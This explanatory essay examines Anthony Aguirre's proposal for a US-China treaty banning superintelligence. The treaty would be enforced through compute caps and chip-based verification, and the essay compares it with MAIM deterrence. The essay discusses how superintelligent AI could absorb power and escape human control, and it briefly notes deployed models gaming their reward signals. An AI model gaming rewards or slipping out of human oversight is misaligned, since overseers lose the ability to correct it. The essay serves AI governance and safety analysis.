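# Anthony Aguirre's Proposals for an International Agreement to Stop the AGI Race

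## Why Aguirre thinks only an agreement can end the race

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. He proposes that the United States, China and other states agree not to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, and that they check one another by tracking the computation such a system would need. He makes the proposal in his own name, and the institute has a separate but compatible official position.

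The proposal comes from an essay that Aguirre posted in four versions between November 2023 and March 2025, starting with *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. The September 2024 version, *Close the Gates* (2024), mostly avoided the term AGI and used "superhuman general-purpose AI" instead. By March 2025 he had retitled the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and returned to the term AGI, with his own definition. He kept the gate metaphor, using "gate closure" to mean the set of rules that would stop anyone from building AGI or superintelligence. He still argues about control in public, most recently in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever* (December 2, 2026).

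### Compute, AGI and superintelligence

Compute is the computation that goes into an AI system, and by extension the chips that supply it. Engineers measure the total in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and the speed in FLOP/s (operations per second). Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve a score. Inference is running the finished model. In early 2025 Aguirre estimated that training a leading model took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. By his estimate, everyone on Earth doing one calculation every five seconds without a break would need around a billion years to do the same work. To estimate the speed needed to match human thought, he starts from the original GPT-4, which needed about 560 trillion operations for each token (a word or part of a word). Human thought runs at roughly seven tokens a second, so a similar model would need a few times 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to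 keep pace with a person.

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence and has no settled meaning. OpenAI publicly defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Aguirre takes the letters to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, and reserves the term for systems that are high on all three. That excludes self-driving cars, which are autonomous but not general, and chatbots that only answer questions, which have little autonomy despite their generality. By high intelligence he means matching or exceeding top human experts at essentially all cognitive work, which no single person can do. Superintelligence is beyond that level. At the low end, he pictures it as a large group of AGIs, each well above the best human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well.

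He expects the gap between the two to close quickly. An AGI could by definition do AI research at least as well as people can, and each improved version could help design the next, a cycle known as recursive self-improvement.

### Four ways for the race to end

Aguirre argues that companies want AGI because it could replace workers one for one, and wages make up a substantial share of a world economy of about $100 trillion. Governments fear that whoever gets there first will gain a military lead that nobody can close. Neither companies nor governments can safely stop alone. A company that pauses leaves the market to its competitors, and officials in the US and China who propose caution hear that the other country will rush ahead.

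Aguirre identifies four ways the race could end: an agreement or some outside force stops it, one party builds AGI and then stops everyone else, the racers destroy one another's capacity to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

People who talk about winning have the second ending in mind, but Aguirre thinks they overlook how hard it would be for the winner to halt the others, who would otherwise catch up soon after. He argues that using military superiority to stop them would mean war, and that cyberattacks would escalate into war. He considers it magical thinking that an AI could be so persuasive that rivals would give up, and he treats the idea of an AI rich enough to buy out whole countries as a joke.

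The situation looks even worse to a rival state. Suppose China sees that an American project is about to succeed, or the United States sees that an Indian one is. The builders could use the system to disempower everyone else if it obeys them, and if it obeys nobody, the rival is in the same danger as the rest of the world. Either way, a nuclear-armed state has reason to seize the system or wreck it, and Aguirre supposes it would rather seize it. The first attacks might be small, such as sabotaging a training run or striking a chip factory. But the attacks can only really stop once all the parties have lost the means to race or the means to attack. Aguirre expects either outcome to take a catastrophic war, because each party believes its survival is at stake.

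Aguirre thinks the fourth ending isn't safe either. Competitors in a race do too little of the slow work that control requires, so power passes to the AI systems. If the competitors do somehow keep control, several hostile states will have enormous capabilities, and he expects that to lead to war again.

That leaves only the first ending, and Aguirre thinks a government can choose it for selfish reasons, because a system that nobody controls would take power from the Chinese Communist Party as surely as from the US government. He cites the late Cold War as a precedent. The two superpowers realized that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered first strike disastrous for the attacker, and significant arms reduction agreements followed. At least China and the United States would each have to decide for themselves not to build superintelligence. Like those agreements, the AI treaty would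 then have a fairly narrow role, assuring each country that the other is keeping to the same decision.

### Whether anyone could keep control

Aguirre's argument depends on the claim that humans would fail to control superintelligence. He first defended this claim in March 2025 with an analogy to a chief executive whose whole company runs 100 times faster than its boss. He also cited a principle from control theory, Ashby's law of requisite variety, which roughly holds that a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary. A person in charge of a superintelligence would have far too few. He wrote that this "approaches a mathematical fact" and explained in a footnote that he hedged because the formal results are less thorough and less vetted than results in pure mathematics.

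Aguirre's November 2025 essay *Control Inversion* gives the longer defence. He sets five conditions for meaningful human control. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why superintelligence would not meet them. Control would pit people against an adversary that is faster and more strategic than they are. Even a system that shared its owners' goals would think too fast and too deeply for them to supervise it meaningfully. And companies under competitive pressure keep handing decisions to AI and underinvesting in safeguards.

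Suppose the slow executive now lives at 1/50th of the company's speed, so that an eight-hour night's sleep lasts 400 hours at the office, or ten working weeks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, describes how well-meaning staff find ways to work around a boss who is hardly ever available, until the company runs itself without anyone having rebelled. This is what Aguirre means when he writes that advanced AI would absorb power, whereas a tool grants it to its user. Whoever built superintelligence first would not control it for long, so winning the race would only settle who brought it into the world.

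Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, found the analogy "quite persuasive". He also thought Aguirre's side was getting harder to rebut, because problems its members had predicted for years, such as models gaming their reward signals, now turn up in deployed products. His case suggests that persuasion alone has limits, since a person can accept most of the argument and still work for one of the competitors.

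Aguirre allows that a controlled superintelligence might be possible if developers built it from formally verified parts, meaning software with mathematical proofs about what it can and cannot do, and expanded its abilities very gradually. This would require reversing current practice almost completely. His claim is therefore about superintelligence built in a hurry with present methods, and a government that trusts its own engineers could take this exception as a reason to try building one.

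### If one side expects to win

The argument is weakest here because it depends on both governments believing that control of AGI will fail. If only one believes this, there will be no treaty. That government will see its rival risking everyone's survival and turn to sabotage, which is the path to war that Aguirre describes.

Even shared doubt about controlling AI may not stop the race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, point out that some Cold War officials thought losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. An official with that outlook might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting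 the atmosphere at three in a million. To stop racing, then, a government needs to believe either that control will probably fail or that losing it would be worse than living under a rival.

The strongest case for racing is that a small lead in AI could become a decisive military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues supply most of this argument, although they reject its conclusion. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI each did world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and together they sped up progress only tenfold. A decade of development would then fit into a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. The leader might use it to track submarines, find every mobile missile launcher and shoot down any missiles the rival still managed to fire. That would remove the rival's nuclear deterrent, and with it the retaliation that Aguirre's argument relies on. The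 first mover could stay ahead for years or permanently. Racing also has some official support. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

Aguirre concedes that such a victory is possible in principle. He answers with the two objections already given, that rivals would strike before the project finished and that the winner would lose control anyway. The first objection depends on the rivals noticing in time. His scenario begins once it is clear that some project is about to succeed, but rivals might not notice a breakthrough made in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a project of this size could stay secret, because satellites can photograph the buildings and a large fraction of the researchers an American project would need are Chinese nationals.

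The second reply is stronger than it first looks, because the fast route to dominance is also the one on which control is hardest. Hendrycks and colleagues, who do not advocate a general halt, judge that losing control is "highly likely and the default" in a full-speed cycle of automated AI research. A slower cycle is easier to supervise but gives the rival time to react. The would-be winner needs a pace fast enough to stay ahead of Beijing's spies and slow enough for its own safety team to keep up. Nobody has shown whether such a pace exists, so a confident government could still decide to try.

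### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to replace the race with deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. They might start with spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and as a last resort fire missiles. Defence is hard because burying a datacentre takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and still leaves it open to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this deterrence already exists, and that it requires only a shared recognition of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations.

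They are scornful of a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want exactly the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would assume the other was cheating and carry on.

Aguirre does not appear to have replied directly to the MAIM proposal, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in March 2025, the same month as his essay. His passage on sabotage comes closest to a reply. The two sides agree on nearly all the facts, including that a rival's superintelligence is a threat whether or not the rival controls it. But Aguirre expects a first attack to escalate to war, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect restraint, provided everyone knows the steps of escalation in advance.

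Aguirre's argument is stronger here, at least for a standoff that has to last. Nuclear deterrence forbids an act that is impossible to miss. Under MAIM, a state must judge from stolen messages and satellite pictures when a rival's research has become intolerable, and then attack a country that may think it has done nothing unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and want states to place datacentres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and open them to inspection so that nobody bombs one that only runs chatbots. They also do not mean the standoff to last for decades.

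Those repairs bring them a good part of the way to a treaty. They objected that nobody could verify a moratorium, and Aguirre's plan is largely about how to verify one. The threat of sabotage might help his plan, since a government that fears an attack on its datacentres has a reason to let inspectors in.

### What to forbid and what to manage

Because a treaty has to cover something definite, Aguirre divides the problem in two ways. First, he separates development that states must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from development they must manage, including the powerful general systems already in use. Prohibitions need crisp definitions and practical checks, while management can work despite grey areas if the institutions are good. Second, he separates international rules from national ones. A ban belongs mostly at the international level because a developer can escape a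 local ban by moving, though Aguirre notes that states could enforce an international ban themselves, as they do under many treaties.

Aguirre's plan has four parts. Standards bodies would define how to count the compute behind a model's output, and developers of large systems would report the total and the speed to a regulator. Governments would put hard caps on both, mainly to block superintelligence, since a cap would have to be quite low to stop AGI as well. Anyone who builds or runs a highly autonomous, general and capable system would face strict liability, paying for harm without proof of fault. All the firms involved would be jointly responsible, and executives would in some cases be criminally responsible. They could avoid this liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A regulator would license systems in tiers, requiring only notification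 at the lowest tier and, at the highest, numerical guarantees of safety and control before development begins.

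## Deciding how much computation to allow

A treaty could limit either the capabilities of AI systems or the compute behind them. Aguirre chooses compute. He says that limiting the capabilities of unpredictable software worldwide looks virtually impossible. Even specialists find capability hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a model's test score often depends heavily on the prompt, the software around the model and the compute it may use while answering. Most tests also become too easy within months or years. Rival governments could therefore argue indefinitely over whether a model had exceeded a capability limit.

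Compute is relatively easy to agree on because, once a standards body has settled the rules, a developer can count operations and an auditor can check the count. Aguirre counts 16-bit operations, because a chip's speed can vary tenfold or more with the precision of its arithmetic. Compute is also scarce, and he compares it to enriched uranium. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border, but AI chips are expensive, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them. A precise number also gives violators less room to argue. Aguirre acknowledges that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk.

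### The caps and where they came from

In March 2025 Aguirre proposed that developers report any model above either 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in speed. Governments would forbid any model above either 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s until an international agreement lifted the cap. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates each quarter, and would eventually attach cryptographically signed totals to every output.

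A cluster of chips running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. A cluster running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s reaches 10²⁷ FLOP, the total at which the ban applies, in the same time. The slower cluster would need more than 30 years to reach that total. Aguirre estimates that the lower speed takes roughly 1,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, so the higher one would take about 100,000.

Earlier versions of the essay had different numbers for the caps, or none. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2023) called the caps N and M without giving values for either.

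| Version | Developers register or report above | Cap on the total | Cap on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | N/100 | N | M |
| September 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| March 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

Aguirre's cap on total computation rose tenfold in six months. His figure for the largest training runs also rose tenfold, from around 10²⁵ FLOP to as much as 10²⁶, so both caps were about ten times the largest runs of their time. Neither cap is based on evidence about the point at which control would fail. In 2024 Aguirre wrote that nobody really knows how far AI can advance before the loss of control becomes unstoppable, and he gave this as a reason to stop near the present level. In 2025 he wrote that a larger or smaller cap might prove justified.

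The speed cap rose by a factor of 10,000, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is harder to explain. At the old cap, the original GPT-4 would run at less than three times the speed of human thought. At the new one, about 25,000 copies could run at human speed, or fewer copies could run much faster. The old cap was hardly practical, because by Aguirre's conversion about ten H100s would have reached it, but the new one no longer keeps AI slow enough for people to follow.

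### Counting the computation behind an answer

Developers could easily avoid a cap if they had to count only the last stage of their work. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre counts every digital computation that could have changed an output if its own result had been different, and calls this set the compute causal graph. It includes the computation used to generate the output, train the model and prepare its training data. If another AI system produced some of that data, the computation behind that system counts too, and so on back to any point where a person significantly changed the input. A computation counts unless there is a clear reason to believe that it made no difference.

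He then defines three quantities:

- Training Compute is the total for the graph behind a neural network.
- Output Compute is the total for the graph behind one output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is the compute that goes into the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP applies to Output Compute, and the cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s to the Inference Compute Rate.

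Here is an invented example. A company trains a large model, the teacher, with 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It spends 5 × 10²⁵ having the teacher write practice material and 10²⁵ training a small student model on that material, which engineers call distillation. The student's own training run took only 10²⁵ FLOP, but Aguirre's count is 86 times higher:

8 × 10²⁶ + 0.5 × 10²⁶ + 0.1 × 10²⁶ = 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is still under the cap. If the company adds material from a second teacher that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the total rises to at least 11.6 × 10²⁶ and the student becomes illegal, although both teachers are legal. A company therefore can't get around the cap by training a small model on material from several large ones.

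Taken literally, the rule may cover too much. Models learn from internet text, some of which AI systems wrote. A developer who couldn't rule out those systems' influence would have to count the computation used to train every large model whose writing appeared in the data, and two or three such models could use up the cap.

Aguirre's exclusions have the opposite effect. If a company trains several models and people decide which to keep, the discarded trials don't count. A company could train twenty models at 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, using eighteen times the cap in total, and report only the 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the model it kept. It would still learn from the discarded models, and companies find better algorithms through experiments like these. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to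 the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by about 37% with the same staff. Tadepalli sees this as a reason to restrict research compute, much of which Aguirre's tally could leave out.

The exclusion requires human judgment, so if an AI system chose the winner, every trial would count. That would heavily burden automated AI research, the route to recursive self-improvement, unless a company could avoid it by having an employee approve the system's choice.

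Some cut-off for human input is unavoidable, because otherwise a question from someone who had read an AI summary that morning would add all the computation behind that summary to the total. But Aguirre leaves "significant" undefined. Suppose the company's staff edit the teacher's material before the student learns from it. If their edits count as significant, the teacher's computation is no longer included, and the student's total falls from 8.6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

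The definitions work better for teams of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. When one agent reads another's message, the computation that produced the message counts toward the reader's next output, so a team in constant contact counts as one system. If the agents are copies of the same model, their shared training run counts only once. Suppose 1,000 copies of the student work together at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. Together they run at a tenth of the speed cap, but their total computation keeps growing and would use up the remaining 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 162 days. After that, the team could not legally produce any more output until a person changed its input enough to reset the count.

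Under this way of counting, the speed cap would also have blocked the scenario from Hendrycks and colleagues in which 10,000 copies of an AI do research at 100 times human pace. At the original GPT-4's compute per token, this takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, forty times the cap. A company could split the copies into forty groups that never exchange results, but then the groups couldn't build on one another's discoveries. The cap would no longer block the scenario if a model of the same ability needed only a fortieth of the compute per token.

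A standards body would still have to decide how to treat ordinary commercial services. For a model that runs steadily, Aguirre approximates the Inference Compute Rate as the speed of the whole cluster. A cluster answering a million unrelated customers might therefore exceed the cap, even though each answer used very little compute.

### When the same capability needs less compute

The main objection to a fixed cap is that developers keep improving algorithms to get the same capability from less compute. Aguirre noted that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition had fallen 2.5-fold a year, and that if the same held for the most capable AI systems, a limit wouldn't stay useful for long. He would have the international agency he proposes lower the cap as algorithms improve. He also accepts that compute might become largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have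 to regulate by risk or capability instead.

For general AI models, Ho and colleagues estimate a faster rate. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models within three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with one recipe, separates the two and gives an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

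By December 2026, Aguirre's caps were 21 months old. If the same compute achieves six times as much each year, it achieves about 23 times (6^1.75) as much after 21 months. To have the effect it had in March 2025, the 10²⁷ FLOP cap would need to fall to about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At that pace, it would need to fall to the reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by autumn 2027.

This estimate is rough. Across the three Llama families, the yearly gain ranges from none to fiftyfold. With no gain, the cap could stay where it is, while a fiftyfold gain would lower it to about 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Aguirre's figure of 2.5 gives a cap of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson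 points out that many of them help large training runs but bring little or no benefit to small ones. Developers under a low cap would therefore miss part of the gain, so a smaller cut than 23-fold might be enough.

Anthropic provided more direct evidence in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

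The figure covers reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This stage can add a lot of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical results from the first stage, which teaches a model to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Aguirre's total at least includes the compute for both stages, so a developer couldn't get around the cap by moving compute from one to the other.

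Anthropic has also lowered the threshold it recommends to regulators. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company used to describe 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for regulation and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that the higher threshold could miss capable models. Aguirre's reporting threshold has held up well, since a company that would have to obey it now recommends the same number.

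Aguirre wrote that a hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on total computation, together with the speed limit, could likely prevent a runaway to superintelligence. But AI systems are already speeding up the research that produces their successors. Tadepalli reports that METR, an independent evaluator, attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli thinks the share is below half after accounting for the growth in research compute, but even then, AI's contribution is an early form of the cycle the cap was meant to stop.

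The cap also would not have stopped the models involved, as far as outsiders can tell. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough to build dangerous systems. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan wrote only about most Claude models, and Nesov's calculation assumes that a stronger one, Claude Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If so, that model would be the first to exceed the cap. Aguirre's accounting would give higher totals for any Claude model that learned from a larger one, as Nesov suspects one of them did.

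A cap near 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP might still do what Aguirre wanted, but it would probably outlaw some models that people already use. Governments would have to withdraw products from the market, which is much harder than forbidding systems that nobody has built. The agency would also need to know how fast algorithms are improving, which it could learn only by measuring what models can do with a given amount of compute, and most companies keep their training compute secret. Governments would have to argue about capability every time they considered revising the cap, which Aguirre's hard number was supposed to prevent.

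## Checking compliance through the chips

Aguirre's plan for verifying the caps relies on how few companies can make AI chips. Besides ASML, the supply chain depends on TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and on NVIDIA, AMD, Google and a few others, which design them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), put TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90%. Aguirre infers that once governments have set a legal limit, they could check compliance with the cooperation of only a handful of large companies.

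Aguirre compares chips to enriched uranium but thinks they are easier to control, because manufacturers can build security into them, as they already do with phones. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, published in AI Frontiers, gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a part of every iPhone that stores cryptographic keys and helps to block unauthorized apps. Apple can also lock a phone remotely after its owner reports it lost, and IBM and Intel sell data-centre processors with features they can unlock remotely.

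### Five functions that depend on a private key

Each chip holds a private key, a long secret number that its owner cannot read or copy. The chip uses this key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the chip signed a message and that the message has not been altered, but cannot use the public key to forge a signature. The chip sends signed statements about what it is or what it has computed, called attestations, to the governor, the party that grants or refuses permission for more computation. By default, the governor in Aguirre's proposal is the company that sold the chip. He lists five functions that such chips would make possible.

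Geolocation relies on the speed of light. A station sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip is at most ct/2 from the station, where c is the speed of light and the 2 accounts for the return trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. Aguirre's formula leaves out the return trip and gives a looser limit of 3,000 km. Guangzhou, for example, is about 2,600 km from Singapore. If a station in Singapore got its reply in 10 milliseconds, the looser limit would allow the chip to be in Guangzhou, while the tighter one would rule out all of mainland China. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer, and several stations together can narrow down its position.

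Allow-listed connections limit the size of a cluster. Each chip carries a list of the other chips it may connect to, and the hardware blocks all other connections. This works because training a large model currently requires very fast links between many chips. A cluster limited to 1,000 H100s would take decades to reach the cap on total computation. The lists would be less effective if developers learned to train one model across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes that this will happen and concludes that the rules would have to cover small data centres too.

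With metered computation, the governor licenses a fixed amount of work, and the chips stop when they have used it up unless a new licence arrives. Suppose a cluster runs at 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the governor issues licences in blocks of 10²⁴ FLOP:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP/s = 10⁴ seconds, or about 2.8 hours

A training run that used the whole cap would need a thousand of these licences. If the governor discovered a violation, it could stop the cluster within 2.8 hours by issuing no more licences. Smaller blocks would shorten the wait, but they would also make lawful users more dependent on an uninterrupted connection to the governor.

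Several parties can share this power. Aguirre suggests that a chip could require signatures from N of M governors, so M − N + 1 refusals would stop the machine. Suppose the governors are the United States, China and an international agency, and two of the three must approve. Stopping a cluster takes two refusals, so China could not halt an American project without the agency's support. If all three must approve, one refusal is enough, and either country could shut down the other's AI industry over a trade dispute. Each rival would like to be able to veto the other's machines without its own being subject to a veto, but no choice of N can give both countries that.

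A speed limit caps how fast a model can run. Aguirre would enforce it through short connection lists or "more sophisticated means", which he does not specify. Metering alone would control only the average speed. A cluster ten times as fast as the cap could use up its licensed 10²⁴ FLOP in 17 minutes and then sit idle until the next licence, so a strict limit requires licensing much smaller blocks of computation or restricting the size of the cluster.

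Attested training produces cryptographic proof that a developer made a model with particular code and data and a particular amount of compute. The caps depend on this function most, because Aguirre's count includes the computation behind a model's training data. Attestations from earlier models could document much of that computation. But his count stops wherever a person significantly changed the input, and an auditor would still have to decide whether a change was significant, because no chip can determine that.

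### Are existing chips good enough?

In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that the relevant chips already had the hardware for a first version of this system. He thought that software and firmware updates could meet many of the requirements within about a year, though a robust system would need later generations of chips.

NVIDIA has since shown that part of this is practical. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described software that uses signal delays to indicate which country a chip is in. NVIDIA had demonstrated it privately and planned to make it optional. The software uses confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that hides data from outsiders during a computation and lets the chip attest to what it is running. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ways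 to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They think all of these checks could be in place in about a year.

Those checks suit a government that can punish the companies it is checking. Rival states need much stronger evidence. Harack and colleagues judge that these states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation today, but think they could after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within a few years. They assume pessimistic conditions, including rapid algorithmic progress and heavy use of AI by armies and intelligence agencies.

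In the proposed scheme, hardware in each data centre produces cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from the code, data and models in use. A commitment reveals nothing about this material, but won't match it if anyone later alters it. The developer later submits the originals to a neutral data centre that the rival states have built and guard together. Software that both sides have reviewed checks that the originals match the commitments and that the computation obeyed the rules, and releases only the result. Inspectors examine the hardware at every site, and monitoring continues after they leave.

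The commitments could come from confidential computing on existing chips or from new devices in the network equipment. Harack and colleagues estimate that developing and installing such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, although nobody knows what it would cost at scale. New functions inside the AI chips themselves would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's compute. Some experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board thought hardware verification between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it was impossible. The board thought that the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference could be verified already or soon.

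Sixteen months after the Oxford report, the field had not settled on a system. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a Safe AI Forum study with Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and describe the mechanisms as varying in maturity. They write that arrangements both countries could accept will require more research, testing and work with officials and companies, and their abstract gives no date for this. Engineers have begun to build, though, and the newsletter Amodo describes a pilot system on a rack of NVIDIA's H200 chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026).

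Aguirre's claim therefore holds for a first version that a government uses on its own companies, but not yet for a treaty between the United States and China.

A complete halt would be easier to verify than Aguirre's cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could immediately start counting chips on site and installing cameras to make sure no chips leave the building. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a December 2026 overview by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Better verification tools would let them turn back on. Aguirre wants data centres to keep running up to a certain limit, so his plan needs those tools from the start.

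### Chips outside the system

Companies have already sold many chips without these controls, and some have reached places they were not supposed to reach. *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* (Tom's Hardware) quotes NVIDIA describing chip smuggling as "a drop in the bucket". *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced one rack of restricted chips to the manufacturer Gigabyte Technology. Aguirre's software updates would not help with chips like these unless the owners chose to install the updates.

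Inspectors can count old chips at a declared site even if the chips cannot report on themselves. Undeclared sites are harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis to show that outsiders can detect a facility with the power of 10,000 H100s, and does not establish how much smaller a detectable site could be. By Aguirre's conversion, 10,000 H100s run at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. But if algorithmic progress had forced the agency to lower the cap to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same site would reach it in 46 days, so inspectors would need to find smaller hidden sites as the cap fell.

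Chinese-made chips are a bigger problem for Aguirre's supply-chain argument. He wants every member state to impose the same requirements on its own manufacturers. The United States would then have to trust chips from Huawei, and China would have to trust chips from NVIDIA. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

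One solution is to monitor a cluster's network, so that neither side has to trust the other's AI chips. The monitoring devices can be much simpler than the chips that train models, so the two countries could make them together in older factories. Two designs from 2026 take this approach, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. The second uses network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable so that others can analyse it. An inspector can then check a cluster of Huawei chips in the same way as a cluster of NVIDIA chips.

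This repairs the plan but removes its main selling point. Aguirre hoped to verify the caps through a few manufacturers, but network devices have to be installed in data centres, including Chinese ones, and inspectors have to go in too. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may block verification before technical limits do.

### Remote controls and secrets

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that officials feared the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, and demanded an explanation of their "backdoor safety risks". In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. NVIDIA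 denied this and wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

The dispute is awkward for Aguirre because Beijing objected to the mere suspicion of functions that he wants to install openly. NVIDIA, whose cooperation he needs most, also rejected kill switches on principle. He would answer that a published control held by several governors is very different from a secret one held by Washington. The distinction is fair, but metered chips still stop working when permission doesn't arrive. If most of the governors were in one bloc and that bloc left the treaty, the other side could lose the use of its data centres. Harack and colleagues likewise note that the location of licensing systems affects how states view the possibility of a member leaving.

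A treaty could avoid much of this by separating verification from the off switch. Devices that only record traffic cannot shut anything down, so a government that accepts them risks exposure but keeps control of its machines. The response to a violation would be slower, however, because the other states would have to confront the violator after the fact, whereas a metered cluster would stop within hours.

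Aguirre responds to worries about secrecy by saying that governors would receive only usage reports, with no access to data or models, and that anyone could inspect the reporting software. But the UN board points out that even a data centre's location or capacity can reveal strategic information. Hardware protections can fail, and the board doubts that confidential computing would keep data secret from every state. Harack and colleagues suggest delaying some checks until the information is less sensitive, and keeping AI facilities away from military sites. They also want research on containerized data centres that armed forces could move to undisclosed locations, though these seem hard to reconcile with geolocation.

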